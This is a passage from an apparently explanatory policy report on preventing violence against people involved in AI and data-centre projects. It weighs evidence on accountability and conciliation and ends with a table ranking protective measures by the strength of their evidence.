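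The evidence that accountability reduces violence is only suggestive. Machine-breaking seems to have receded where regulation and welfare arrived, but repression may have contributed. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on a survey of 1,575 people in Chicago, found that people who thought the authorities treated them fairly were more inclined to obey the law. But the survey asked about ordinary offences such as speeding and shoplifting, which are much less serious than attempted murder, and nobody has tested whether accountability reduces AI-related violence.

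Accountability could create a new risk, because a named person is easier to blame. Gibson was a highly accountable official. Residents knew his name, how to reach him and where he stood on the project, but somebody still shot at his home. Organisations can reduce this risk by publishing an office and a way to reach it, keeping home addresses private, and making sure that the person named can correct mistakes.

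Critics also object that concessions after an attack reward it. If a council cancelled a data centre the week after someone shot at a councillor, others might conclude that shooting works. Animal-rights militants declared victory after frightening Dario Ringach into giving up his research, and the attacks on his colleagues continued.

Officials should not let an attacker decide whether a reform goes ahead. A council that was already considering a right of appeal should continue on the same timetable and for the same reasons as before. Dropping the idea would punish the residents who had asked for it peacefully. There is also some evidence, from a conflict that has little in common with disputes over AI, that conciliation does not generally encourage attacks. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth, 2012) examined Israel's actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004.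 Conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer terrorist attacks, while repressive ones were followed by more attacks or made no difference.

### What each group could do

The table lists the measures with the best evidence first.

| Measure | Who could take it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate threats and preparations, not opinions | Company security staff, police | Strong. Critics are so numerous and attackers so rare that opinion is almost useless for finding an attacker |
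| Protect assistants, guards, families, researchers and local officials as well as executives | Companies, councils | Fairly good. Past attacks injured bystanders, and substitution happens in some cases |
| Tell someone who can act when a colleague or fellow member talks about violence | Campaigners, AI researchers | Moderate. Acquaintances often know something, but nobody has measured how many attacks reporting prevents |
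| Prosecute offenders without putting a whole movement under suspicion | Police, prosecutors, legislators | Moderate. Some broad crackdowns were followed by more violence, but in very different conflicts |
| Name those responsible for AI decisions, allow appeals and give residents a real say over data centres | Companies, regulators, councils | Weak. The historical support is suggestive and nobody has tested it for AI |

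A measure can be worth adopting even if it ranks low in the table. People wronged by an automated decision deserve an appeal whether or not it prevents violence, so companies and officials can offer one without waiting for better evidence.

Terrorism researchers could improve the evidence for the last measure. Abrams reports that fourteen American states were considering a pause on new data centres in June 2026, and thinks such pauses may release some of the pressure behind the violence. If only some states adopt a pause, researchers could compare how threats against local officials change in states with and without one. They would need to start counting before the laws take effect, and to include threats and harassment because attacks alone are too rare to compare.
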